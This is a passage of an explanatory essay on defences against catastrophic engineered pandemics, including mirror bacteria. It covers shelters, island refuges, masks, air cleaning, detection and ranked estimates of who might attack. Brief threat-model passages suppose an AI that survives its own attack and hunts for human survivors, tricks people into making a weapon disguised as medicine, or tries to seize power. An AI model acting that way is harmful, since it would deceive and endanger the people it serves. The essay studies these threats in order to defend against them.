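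- The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells, according to ECOticias.

The line between useful and dangerous work is still disputed. Almost nobody wants to ban mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. WHO reports that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins.

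Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed strategy in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report published in July. They argue that prevention must come first because containment and defence may become impossible after the first successful experiment. They recommend that the United States publicly commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so, and work openly with China. They would treat medicines and resilience only as "constrained contingencies".

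If prevention fails, shelters may be among the few things that help. But building them on a large scale could alarm rivals, as other civil defence can, and Kalra and colleagues want the United States to avoid anything that could start a competition. They think some states might pursue mirror life in the mistaken belief that it could be controlled as a weapon. Good shelters could encourage that belief. Publishing research on shelter designs and sharing it with China would carry less of this risk than building shelters in secret.

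### Filtered air for a year

In RAND's saturating scenario, a pathogen such as a mirror bacterium multiplies outdoors until it is as common in the air as all natural bacteria are now. Patel and colleagues assume that this takes one year and that no medicine is available until then. People notice the danger quickly because plants and animals start dying where the pathogen first appears.

The scenario is again deliberately severe. The outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 of the bacteria per cubic metre during the first year, and a single one is enough to infect. A person breathes about one cubic metre of air an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours, so someone without protection would breathe in

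10,000 × 1 × 8,760 ≈ 88 million bacteria

To reduce that to about one, the person's protection must cut exposure roughly 100 million-fold, averaged over the whole year. A half-mask that cuts exposure 200-fold would still let in 50 bacteria an hour outdoors.

Patel and colleagues propose "safe zones", buildings that people could live in for months. In one design, builders seal the gaps in a warehouse or gymnasium, and fans push in outdoor air through two high-grade filters in a row. Each filter stops 99.99 per cent of the bacteria, so in theory only one in 100 million gets through both. The fans also keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out rather than in. People wear masks while they work in the building, but eat and sleep without them in tents inside it, which have their own filters and higher pressure. Anyone coming in passes through an air lock that cleans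 the air and disinfects their suit.

On paper, the building alone cuts exposure 200 million-fold, and the tents inside it bring the figure to four trillion. These results assume that no air leaks in at all. The report's formula for a building's protection is

(S + C + L) ÷ (S × F + L)

where S is the filtered air supplied each hour, C is the air cleaned indoors and L is the air that leaks in, all measured as multiples of the building's volume. F is the fraction of bacteria that gets through the filters. With S and C both equal to 1, no leaks, and F at one in 100 million, the answer is 200 million.

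Suppose unfiltered air equal to a thousandth of the building's volume leaks in every hour, perhaps because wind overcomes the fans or a door seal is worn. The building's protection factor falls from 200 million to about 2,000. A masked employee who worked there for eight hours a day would breathe in roughly 73 bacteria over the year, even if the filters worked perfectly. The seals and the air pressure therefore matter far more than a third filter would.

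Protecting people outdoors is even harder. Patel and colleagues assume that vital workers spend four hours a day outside, or 1,460 hours a year. By their formula, the workers' suits would have to cut exposure at least 14.6 million-fold. (Their report gives 43.8 million, which corresponds to 12 hours a day.) A mask that filters outdoor air is unlikely to achieve that. A gas-tight suit with its own air supply might, but Patel and colleagues have no estimate of how well such suits work in practice.

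In the second year the air would contain a million bacteria per cubic metre, 100 times the first-year average, and everyone would need 100 times as much protection. A delay in developing medicines would be dangerous even for people in a shelter with plenty of food.

Patel and colleagues know of no structure tested to the standard they propose. They are also unsure whether filters in series work as well as engineers assume, because experiments at Los Alamos in the 1970s found diminishing returns. They recommend a six-month research project costing tens of millions of dollars, followed by prototypes. The first finished shelters would go to national leaders and the workers they depend on, and Patel and colleagues do not estimate the cost of protecting everyone else.

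The requirement of 100 million depends heavily on worst-case assumptions. If the air contained an average of one bacterium per cubic metre, and it took 100 to infect someone, protection of about 88 to one would be enough for a year. An ordinary reusable half-mask could provide that outdoors, and a carefully sealed house with a good filter could provide it indoors. Failure in RAND's scenario is therefore not a good reason to dismiss simple equipment. Measuring how mirror molecules behave in soil and blood, without making a living cell, might narrow the range of protection needed.

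### Islands

An island is the oldest kind of refuge from a disease that spreads between people. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on ships, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the authorities let a ship from New Zealand land with sick passengers, and about a fifth of the population died.

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, first published in 2019, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored 20 island nations on their population, location, resources and society. They wanted a refuge that could rebuild a large technological society, which demands much more than keeping a few families alive. According to the University of Otago, Australia came first because it produces far more energy and food than it needs, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

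An island nation has advantages over a bunker. New Zealand already has more than five million people, with farms, hospitals, universities and power stations, so nobody has to build a refuge or persuade people to live in it. The extra cost is mainly for reserve supplies and plans to close the border.

However, New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its petrol and diesel, so its farms and lorries would depend on stored fuel or some substitute if imports stopped. A score based on peacetime statistics cannot show how well a country would manage without foreign medicines, machine parts or computer chips.

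The border must also close in time and stay closed. In 2020, New Zealand went 102 days without a known case of COVID-19 spreading locally before an outbreak began in Auckland, and investigators never established how the virus got in. With a disease that killed nearly everyone, one such failure could be fatal. Several islands that closed their borders independently would be safer than one. None would be safe from an organism that travelled on the wind, although Patel and colleagues suggest investigating whether Arctic air would contain fewer of the bacteria.

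### Purpose-built and improvised shelters

A purpose-built shelter holds far fewer people but can keep out contaminated air. *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (Evan Osnos, 2017) describes a former missile silo in Kansas that a developer had converted into underground flats for about $20 million. The developer said it could hold 75 people and had enough food and fuel for five years. That is about $270,000 per person. At the same price, shelter for 1,000 people would cost about $270 million, and for all 340 million Americans about $90 trillion, roughly three years of the country's economic output.

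Food is a small part of the cost. An adult needs about 0.7 kilograms of dried staples a day, so 1,000 people would eat some 250 tonnes a year. That would fit in about ten large lorries and might cost half a million dollars. If each person used 15 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and basic washing, the shelter would need about 5,500 cubic metres a year, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. It would therefore need a well and a way to purify water. Its fans, pumps and filters must run continuously, so it also needs spare parts and people who can make repairs.

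Stored food eventually runs out, and a refuge that grows its own is much harder to build. Eight people lived for two years from 1991 in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, and grew most of their food. The complex cost around $150 million, yet its oxygen level fell from 21 per cent to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump in more. A refuge that draws filtered air from outside would avoid that failure, but the project showed how little eight people can produce even with expensive equipment and outside help.

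Where there is no time or money for such buildings, people could adapt existing ones. Patel and colleagues suggest a kit with sealing materials, a ventilation unit that fits an ordinary door frame, and a lined tent that turns one room into a cleaner living space. If a threat came before these kits were ready, governments could seal warehouses and put military tents with filtered air inside, or let people live in the clean rooms where factories make electronics and medicines. Coefficient Giving's proposals for buildings with built-in barriers rest on the similar idea that ordinary structures can keep out much of what people would otherwise breathe.

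Improvised shelters would leak more than purpose-built ones, but there could be far more of them. If ten thousand adapted buildings each had a 1 per cent chance of lasting the year, an average of 100 would still be working at the end of it. That result depends on the 1 per cent figure being accurate. If a sealing method had a flaw that affected every building, all ten thousand could fail together.

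### How many people would have to survive?

Vermeer's estimate of a few thousand people is cautious by historical standards. Genetic studies of Māori suggest that the first Polynesian settlers of New Zealand included between 50 and 230 women, and the settlers' descendants populated the country. A group of several hundred can therefore be enough if it has a healthy environment and knows how to live in it.

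But small groups may not keep advanced skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia around 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that such a small population gradually lost complicated techniques, such as making bone tools and fitted clothing, because it had too few expert teachers. Other anthropologists dispute this explanation and suggest the Tasmanians may have had less use for those tools. Either way, they survived for thousands of years without developing anything like an industrial economy.

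Growth would also be slow. A population of one thousand growing by 2 per cent a year would double every 35 years and take about 350 years to reach one million. By then, no one alive would remember how to run a power station. The group would need books, seeds, simple tools and teachers, and would probably have to start with technology that a village could repair. An island population of five million could keep much more of its existing knowledge.

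Refuges for a few dozen people make most sense as part of a larger plan. Their occupants could join others once it was safe, if they had agreed beforehand how to make contact.

### Three attackers

Some attackers die in the epidemic they start, or stop after a single release. A refuge is most likely to work against these attackers because it has to withstand only one epidemic. If ten refuges each had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would fail would be about one in 1,000.

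A refuge may not detect an outbreak in time to keep infected people out. Suppose the disease spreads silently, as in RAND's silent scenario, and nobody detects it until 1 per cent of the population is infected. A refuge that then admitted 1,000 people at random would let in ten infected people on average, with about a one in 23,000 chance of letting in none. A random group of 50 would have a 60 per cent chance of being free of infection. If the 1,000 people were split among 20 separate compartments of 50, about 12 compartments would be free of infection, and about 600 people would survive.

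Testing and quarantine would improve those odds but can fail. In 2020, 57 of the 61 crew of an Argentine fishing boat caught COVID-19 at sea, although they had all spent two weeks in quarantine and tested negative before sailing. Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley proposed a more reliable solution in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects* (2022). Teams would take turns living in a refuge in normal times, with thorough testing as they came and went, so that somebody would already be inside when an alarm came. This would cost more than an empty bunker, since the teams would need salaries and regular replacements.

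Attackers who infiltrate the refuge are more dangerous. They could place a follower among the occupants, bribe a supplier or tamper with the filters. Aum's members included doctors and scientists, whom a refuge would want to recruit. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case was also a trusted scientist.

Infiltration could also cause refuges to fail together. If one company maintained the filters in all ten, and there was a 5 per cent chance that an attacker had corrupted it, the chance of losing every refuge would be at least 5 per cent, not the 0.1 per cent calculated for independent refuges. Adding ten more refuges with the same supplier would hardly reduce that risk, but using different designs, suppliers and managers would. Dividing each refuge into compartments would also help, because an infected infiltrator could then endanger 50 people rather than 1,000. Secrecy makes a refuge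 harder to infiltrate because fewer people know about it, but flaws may go unnoticed if nobody outside can inspect it.

The hardest attacker to withstand is one that survives its own attack and searches for survivors. An AI with machines to maintain it could look for warm air from vents, electricity use, or old records of who bought filters and tonnes of rice. Even governments struggle to keep large shelters secret forever. The United States hid a bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia for about 30 years, until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992.

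Suppose there were 100 refuges and the AI destroyed a tenth of those remaining each year. After ten years about 35 would be left, and after 50 years probably none or one. More refuges would prolong the search, but they would save humanity only if something changed in the meantime, such as the AI breaking down or the survivors finding a way to fight it. Contaminated air would make the survivors' position worse, because robots could work outdoors and people could not.

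An AI that still depended on human workers might lose its power stations while the refuges still had food, so a few years of supplies could be enough to outlast it. Refuges and long-lasting stores are a serious defence against this kind of attacker.

### Are there enough refuges already?

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, argued in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015) that new refuges would make a difference in only a narrow range of disasters. Many people already live in remote places, work on submarines or have access to government shelters. A new bunker would add little in a disaster that some of these people would survive, and a disaster that killed them all might also kill the people in the bunker.

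This objection is strong when the disease spreads only between people and the attacker stops after one release. Vermeer's team also regarded isolated communities as the main barrier to extinction. An epidemic could not easily reach every Pacific island, Arctic settlement and uncontacted tribe, particularly after ships and aircraft had stopped.

But many of these communities are less isolated than they look. In December 2020, COVID-19 infected 36 people at a Chilean base in Antarctica. Like every other base there, it relies on outside deliveries. A missile submarine carries about 150 people and food for roughly three months. Uncontacted tribes can feed themselves indefinitely, but they often have little immunity to common diseases, and nobody could warn them to avoid infected strangers.

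Cheap improvements to existing communities therefore look more valuable than new bunkers against this kind of disease. A remote island could store a year's supply of medicine and fuel, agree on when to turn ships away, and practise turning them away. These preparations would also help it in less extreme epidemics.

Beckstead's objection is much weaker for the saturating scenario. Islanders who breathe unfiltered air are no safer than anyone else once the organism arrives, and very few existing shelters can filter air well enough for a year. A few tested, purpose-built refuges could therefore provide protection that humanity does not already have. They would be most useful if they held drug laboratories and stocks of the few antibiotics that might work, since their occupants could not just wait for the danger to pass.

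### Little help against coercion

Refuges hardly help a government resist an attacker's threats, because most of its people would still be outside them. The government might even find it harder to refuse the attacker's demands if voters knew that their leaders had places in a refuge and they did not.

Shelters for leaders could help deter some states in a different way, by ensuring that somebody survived to order retaliation. This deterrence by punishment requires the survivors to know who attacked them. A refuge for a thousand farmers, doctors and engineers would not deter states even in this way, because its occupants could not order retaliation.

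## Protecting everyone: one funder's plan and its ranking of attackers

*The Four Pillars*, which Snyder-Beattie published on 2 October 2025, describes a plan to protect whole populations rather than the few people who could fit in a refuge. The plan comes from his team at the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Its pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep germs out or kill them, early detection, and medicines that scientists develop once they know what is spreading. Snyder-Beattie thinks a determined effort could put the first three in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

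That price is low partly because it does not cover everyone. It includes up to $500 million for masks for 30 million American workers, $10 million a year for research on clean buildings, and $100 million a year for detection. Masks for all 340 million Americans would cost billions, and Snyder-Beattie wants governments to buy those too.

### Why the plan starts from the body

A government could list the most dangerous pathogens and prepare a vaccine or drug against each. Snyder-Beattie thinks this works well against natural diseases but fails against an intelligent enemy, who can choose something not on the list. Until recently, for example, hardly any list would have included mirror bacteria.

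Preparing for the right disease may not be enough either. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours about Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Preparing for a specific disease is also expensive. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and that vaccine is useless against almost any other disease.

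The plan therefore starts from the few ways a pathogen can enter the body, mainly through the airways, mouth, eyes and broken skin. People can boil water, cook food, disinfect surfaces and wear goggles, but they cannot stop breathing. The lungs also have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes. Rich countries have largely ended epidemics spread by dirty water but still have respiratory pandemics. A filter that stops small particles works even if nobody has identified the germs they carry.

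This reasoning covers only attacks on human bodies, not on crops. Snyder-Beattie's team believes attacks on human bodies account for the vast majority of catastrophic risk. He estimates that factories able to feed all Americans on bacteria grown from natural gas would cost about $500 billion, at least 500 times the budget for the first three pillars.

### Masks for a whole country

*The Four Pillars* compares five kinds of equipment by price and by protection factor, which is how many times fewer particles a wearer breathes in.

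| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05 to $0.10 | $0.05 to $0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10 to 100 | $0.50 to $1 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100 to more than 1,000 | $20 to $80 | $0.10 to $0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | About 1 million | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 |

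The plan favours elastomeric half-masks that also filter the air the wearer breathes out. If an infected person and a healthy person each wear a mask that cuts exposure 100-fold, the healthy person's exposure falls 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop any disease that spreads between people, because a person can breathe out only so much infectious material.

His team tests the idea on measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. By its estimate, a measles patient in a typical workplace infects at most one person every four minutes on average. A 10,000-fold reduction would extend that to 40,000 minutes, or about 28 days of continuous contact. But if each mask provided only the 10-fold reduction that American regulators assume, the combined reduction would be 100-fold, and the first infection could come after less than seven hours. The claim depends on how well ordinary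 people wear the masks. Snyder-Beattie acknowledges that his team had not yet worn them for a full working week.

The model of mask Snyder-Beattie showed 80,000 Hours cost Wiblin about $50. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that a cheaper silicone, a simpler design and mass production could cut the price to $10, and he hopes for $5. At $10 each, masks for all Norwegians would cost a little over $50 million, and for all Americans $3.4 billion. For the whole world he suggests $100 billion, in case the price doesn't fall as far as he hopes.

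Snyder-Beattie says that covering every American would cost about a hundredth of what the country spends on missile defence, which he puts at $10 billion a year. That is roughly right if the masks last 20 years, since the $3.4 billion cost then averages $170 million a year. But the notes to *The Four Pillars* say that manufacturers typically recommend storing masks for only about five years, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency assumes a price of $22 a mask. On those figures, the country would spend $7.5 billion every five years, or $1.5 billion a year, which is about nine times as much but still less than a sixth of the missile defence budget.

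Delivering the masks could be harder than buying them. The plan aims for most of the world's critical workers to have a mask within 24 hours. One reader of *The Four Pillars* doubted that the US disaster agency could manage this in a worldwide emergency, since it would have to know where every mask should go, find enough people to move them and prevent theft. Another reader suggested using the military's supply agency, which already has a national distribution network. Even so, $500 million for 30 million masks leaves less than $17 per mask, including storage and transport, while at $22 each the masks alone would cost $660 million.

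The US health and homeland security departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric masks in 2023 and 2024. That is 9 per cent of the plan's first target and less than 1 per cent of what the whole population would need.

Snyder-Beattie went too far when he said that $50 million would mean no more pandemics in Norway. These masks prevent infection only while people wear them, and they are uncomfortable, muffle speech and collect moisture. He expects people to put up with this if infection means almost certain death. They might not for a disease like COVID-19, which he describes as deadly enough to kill many people but perhaps not to make everyone take drastic precautions.

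### Air that people can breathe without a mask

People have to take off their masks to eat and sleep. If the organism is also in the soil and dust, they can do so safely only in rooms with clean air, so the plan looks for ways to make such rooms from materials a country already has.

One option is glycol vapour, made from the family of chemicals used in theatrical fog machines. At concentrations too low to see, it dries out germs and damages their outer layers. Snyder-Beattie cites tests in 1940s military barracks where the vapour cut airborne germs about 10,000-fold, but he later added that this is close to a best case. He expects a reduction of about 30-fold in an ordinary building, where moving air carries the vapour away. He considers glycol very safe to breathe but wants more studies of long exposure.

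It is uncertain whether the United States makes enough triethylene glycol to supply vapour to all its buildings. According to *The Four Pillars*, the country makes about 80,000 tonnes a year, and treating one cubic metre of building for a year takes between 0.5 and 30 grams. That is enough for between 2.7 billion and 160 billion cubic metres. All American buildings together contain about 90 billion, so the supply could be nearly twice what the country needs or only 3 per cent of it. A few inexpensive measurements in real houses would narrow this range.

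The plan's figure for American ethanol production, which it uses to estimate how often surfaces could be cleaned, looks wrong. It gives production as 550 million tonnes a year, enough to disinfect the floor of every home almost four times a day. The industry makes about 16 billion gallons a year, or 48 million tonnes, enough to clean those floors about once every three days. The mistake matters little to the plan because floors are a minor route of infection and other disinfectants are available, including hypochlorous acid, which people can make from salt water and an electric current.

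Filters do not have the same supply problem. About 60 per cent of American houses have a heating fan strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and Snyder-Beattie's team thinks people could make such filters from the fibreglass in their walls. The team wants a guide that would let a randomly chosen group of people convert a building within two weeks and cut the germs inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Laboratories already keep mice without working immune systems alive in rooms that rely on plastic sheeting, filters and careful staff, but those staff have training and proper equipment that a household with tape and insulation would lack. When Snyder-Beattie described the idea, nobody was working on it full-time.

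Ultraviolet lamps could also kill germs in the air. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* finds that lamps shining across the upper part of a room are more cost-effective than other ways of improving indoor air, and safe if installed correctly. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can shine directly on people, might reduce catastrophic risk the most, but it lacks long-term safety data and the report judges it too expensive to install everywhere. Snyder-Beattie also considers it a longer-term measure, since it could not be installed everywhere within two years.

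*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues for lamps and filters over masks because people are lazy and make mistakes, whereas a lamp keeps working once installed. Widespread lamps might even end an outbreak before anyone knew it had started, which stored masks cannot do. The essay's author had worked on far-UVC and acknowledges a possible bias towards it.

Simple arithmetic supports the preference. Someone who wears a mask with a factor of 100 for 90 per cent of the time they are exposed, and nothing for the rest, still breathes in

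0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

or about 11 per cent of the germs. The mask's real protection is therefore only ninefold. Air cleaning that cut germs tenfold all the time would do slightly better with no effort from anyone. Unlike a mask, though, it does not travel with a worker who has to enter an untreated building or sit beside a patient.

### Early warning and late medicines

The plan's target is to detect any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, the pathogen has to be detected by the time about 0.1 per cent of people have caught it. Growing from 0.1 to 50 per cent takes about nine doublings, or 27 days, and slightly longer because the spread slows as fewer people are left to infect.

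Existing systems are not that sensitive. Coefficient Giving funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which reads the genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 American sewer systems and in nasal swabs from passengers on the Boston subway. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 it could detect a disease before 1 per cent of a population had caught it. From that point, the disease takes only about 17 days to reach half the population. Detecting it at 0.1 per cent takes roughly ten times as much sampling and so costs about ten times as much.

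The observatory has already found that influenza C was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city. Ordinary testing had missed this because doctors think influenza C is rare and seldom test for it. But the observatory could miss a dangerous bacterium that resembles a harmless one, because its staff remove most bacteria from their samples to make viruses easier to find.

A scientist in Nigeria who read *The Four Pillars* pointed out that many places have no central sewers and that laboratories there struggle to afford sequencing supplies. The scientist had a portable sequencer but could not get funding to monitor military barracks. If a disease starts in a region without monitoring, travellers may carry it abroad before any other country's system detects it.

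Snyder-Beattie relies on medicines to end the emergency, but not to protect people during its first months. Governments and vaccine developers hope to produce a new vaccine within 100 days, but he notes that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about 80 per cent of China's population in six weeks. People might have to take antibiotics every day as a precaution against mirror bacteria, and he estimates that the entire American output of antibiotics would cover about a tenth of the US population.

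Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful about the long run because of an idea he calls the wrench hypothesis. The hypothesis is that anything that copies itself needs delicate machinery, which some simple molecule should be able to jam without harming people, as antibiotics do in bacteria. A defender could mass-produce the molecule, while an attacker's poisons do not multiply by themselves. He presents this as a hunch about future technology and does not expect the technology to be ready by the plan's deadline.

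### Where workers come before everyone else

Snyder-Beattie thinks governments should make protecting everyone their first priority. In his view, any rational national security official would want a mask for each citizen. If there are too few masks, somebody has to choose who gets one, and some of those choices will be wrong. A crisis may also need more workers than planners expect. If an AI were trying to seize power, for example, people might have to leave home to repair hacked systems or shut down data centres.

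He settles for protecting only vital workers when the money comes from private donors. Thirty million masks would cost $300 million at $10 each, or $150 million at $5, which a group of philanthropists could afford without waiting for a government. *The Four Pillars* cites estimates that the United States would need to protect between 12 and 45 million workers to prevent collapse. That range reflects the same uncertainty as the lists of vital workers.

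Protecting only these workers is not enough if the air outdoors is dangerous, because most households would eventually have to go out for supplies or repairs. The plan suggests that people could build powered respirators from vacuum cleaners, household filters and plastic bags. These may be better than nothing, but somebody would need to test the designs before an emergency, because it is hard to tell by looking whether a hood leaks.

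The workers covered by the plan are mostly American. Snyder-Beattie chose to start with the United States because it produces enough food and energy for itself, but he wants to extend protection to other countries. Doing so would have practical as well as moral benefits. Some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, so a country that protected only its own workers might be unable to make the medicine needed to end the emergency.

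### How the plan could fail

Snyder-Beattie names human error as one of the plan's main weaknesses, because much of it works only in theory. Another is that disease might coincide with a nuclear war, or with cyberattacks and drones, which would make most of the plan much harder to carry out.

The plan also assumes that someone will stop the attacker. Snyder-Beattie expects powerful countries to crush a state that released such a disease, and the whole world to hunt a terrorist who did. He is less confident that anyone could stop an AI spread across many computers, which might trick people into making the next weapon by passing it off as medicine.

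A New Zealand researcher who studies islands as refuges noticed that the plan moves straight from early warning to technology. It skips the option of keeping a disease out altogether, which a country can do if it acts in time. The researcher says that places that tried to exclude or eliminate COVID-19 had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age. Border controls suit islands best, but several large economies, including Japan and Australia, are islands.

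### Which attackers are most likely?

The four pillars are supposed to work whoever the attacker is. Efforts to prevent an attack depend much more on who might carry it out, and Snyder-Beattie has made rough numerical estimates of who that would be. He considers catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, and initially excludes AI attackers.

| Source | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
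| Accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists | About 5% | 1 to 10% |
| State weapons programmes | About 15% | 5 to 25% |
| Terrorists and other non-state attackers | About 80% | 65 to 95% |

He gives civilian accidents only 5 per cent of the risk because a pathogen bad enough to cause such a catastrophe would probably need deliberate design. Mirror bacteria are the only exception he knows of, and the 5 per cent is partly in case there are others. He attributes more than 80 per cent of the risk from states to accidental or unauthorised releases, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the total risk for deliberate use by a government. He ranks non-state attackers first because he thinks many people already have the motive, and AI may give them the means.

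He puts AI systems that attack on their own initiative in a separate category, which he says might end up larger than the other three combined. If it were as large as those three, the share of each human category would halve, so non-state attackers would fall from 80 to 40 per cent.

Snyder-Beattie warns against taking the numbers literally, because they come from rough judgement and not from physical limits like those behind the four pillars. The ranking is especially sensitive to his estimate of the danger from non-state attackers. If that estimate is ten times too high, because they lack the motive or the skill, their weight falls from 80 to 8, while states keep 15 and civilian accidents 5. States then account for 54 per cent of a much smaller total, non-state attackers for 29 per cent and civilian accidents for 18 per cent.

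That would change what prevention should focus on. Screening synthetic DNA orders and restricting what AI models reveal are sensible if most of the danger comes from people with few resources, but inspections and safer facilities matter more if states are the greater danger. The evidence from Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshees is too thin to settle which judgement is right.

### Thorstad's doubts about the size of the risk

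Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1 to 3 per cent chance that a biological catastrophe will threaten human survival within our lifetimes. In December 2023, before Snyder-Beattie published his ranking, Thorstad argued that estimates of this size are too high. Thorstad was replying mainly to Ord, who estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Thorstad mainly objects that the usual evidence does not support such numbers. Laboratory leaks show that pathogens escape, but not that an escaped pathogen could end civilisation. A US government-commissioned report of about a thousand pages on risky virus research modelled at most 80 million deaths. One specialist he quotes concluded that in 20 years of work, Soviet scientists never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a single battle. Thorstad adds that probabilities can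 be far smaller than people tend to imagine, so someone who claims 1 in 30 rather than 1 in a billion needs to give a detailed argument.

Thorstad also points out that Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett had earlier published much lower estimates. Many were orders of magnitude below those of other prominent people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Thorstad thinks even these lower figures have little support.

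Thorstad wrote in the essay that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader replied that the right comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The reader also noted that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 is a poor guide to what amateurs could do in 2085. Both replies are fair, but they show only that a high risk is possible, not that it is as high as 1 in 30.

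The warning about mirror bacteria, which came a year after Thorstad's essay, partly meets his demand for a concrete threat because it describes a specific mechanism. The probabilities are still one person's judgement. Snyder-Beattie had put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 per cent, and he thinks scientists' decision to avoid making them has cut this by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25 per cent. He chose the most hopeful combination of his own figures, which give a range of 0.25 to 1 per cent.

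Thorstad's criticism does not much weaken the case for giving everyone a mask. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of a 50 per cent chance within 25 years of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19. At a steady rate, that is about a 43 per cent chance over a mask's 20-year life. If such a pandemic killed a million Americans without the masks, and the masks prevented only a tenth of those deaths, they would save 43,000 lives on average for $3.4 billion, or about $80,000 each. American regulators routinely accept costs of more than $10 million to save a life, so the purchase would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were zero.

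### One budget and three ways to spend it

Refuges are much harder to justify without a risk of extinction. An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of protection depends on what a defender counts. Suppose a government can spend the same sum on protecting the whole population, protecting vital workers or providing refuges. Over the life of the equipment, there is a 1 per cent chance of a coercive attack that kills 10,000 people, a 0.5 per cent chance of a mass-casualty attack that kills 100 million, and a 0.01 per cent chance of an extinction attempt that would kill all 8 billion.

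Protecting the whole population prevents 30 per cent of deaths in the coercive attack and 20 per cent in the mass-casualty attack. It also stops one extinction attempt in 100 and saves everyone. The expected number of lives saved is therefore

- coercive attack: 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.3 = 30
- mass-casualty attack: 0.005 × 100,000,000 × 0.2 = 100,000
- extinction attempt: 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 8,000

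Protecting vital workers prevents 15 per cent of deaths in the mass-casualty attack and has a one in 20 chance of keeping 50 million people alive through an extinction attempt. Refuges help only in an extinction attempt, where they have a one in five chance of saving 10,000 people.

| Protection | Coercive attack | Mass-casualty attack | Extinction attempt | Expected lives saved | Extinction attempts that fail because of it |
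|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 30 | 100,000 | 8,000 | 108,030 | 1% |
| Vital workers | 0 | 75,000 | 250 | 75,250 | 5% |
| Refuges | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |

Someone who wants to save the most lives would protect the whole population first, then vital workers, and would hardly consider refuges. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives would reverse that order and start with refuges. The table also undervalues protection against coercion, because it includes deaths but not the concessions a government would otherwise have made.

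Most people care about both present lives and humanity's survival. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, notes that reducing biological risk becomes especially important to those who place high moral value on humanity's long-term future. In this example, it is possible to calculate how much weight the future needs. Refuges prevent extinction in 19 more attempts out of 100 than protection for the whole population does. With a 0.01 per cent chance of an attempt, that is an extra 0.0019 per cent chance that humanity survives. To make up for the 108,030 lives, survival would have to be worth

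108,030 ÷ 0.000019 ≈ 5.7 billion lives

About 130 million babies are born each year, so births would reach that number in about 44 years. Anyone who valued people born over the next 50 years as much as people alive today would choose refuges.

That conclusion depends heavily on the chance of an extinction attempt, so Thorstad's doubts matter here. If the chance were 100 times smaller, the total for the whole population would fall only to about 100,000 lives. But survival would have to be worth about 530 billion lives, or some 4,000 years of births at the present rate, before refuges ranked first. A defender would then have to care about people in the very distant future and be confident that the refuges' occupants could rebuild.

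The attacker's behaviour can also change the order. Suppose it hunts for survivors, so that refuges defeat only 2 per cent of extinction attempts instead of 20 per cent, while protecting vital workers still defeats 5 per cent and protecting the population 1 per cent. Protecting vital workers then comes first even for someone who counts only extinction, because 50 million people with working power stations have some chance of fighting back.
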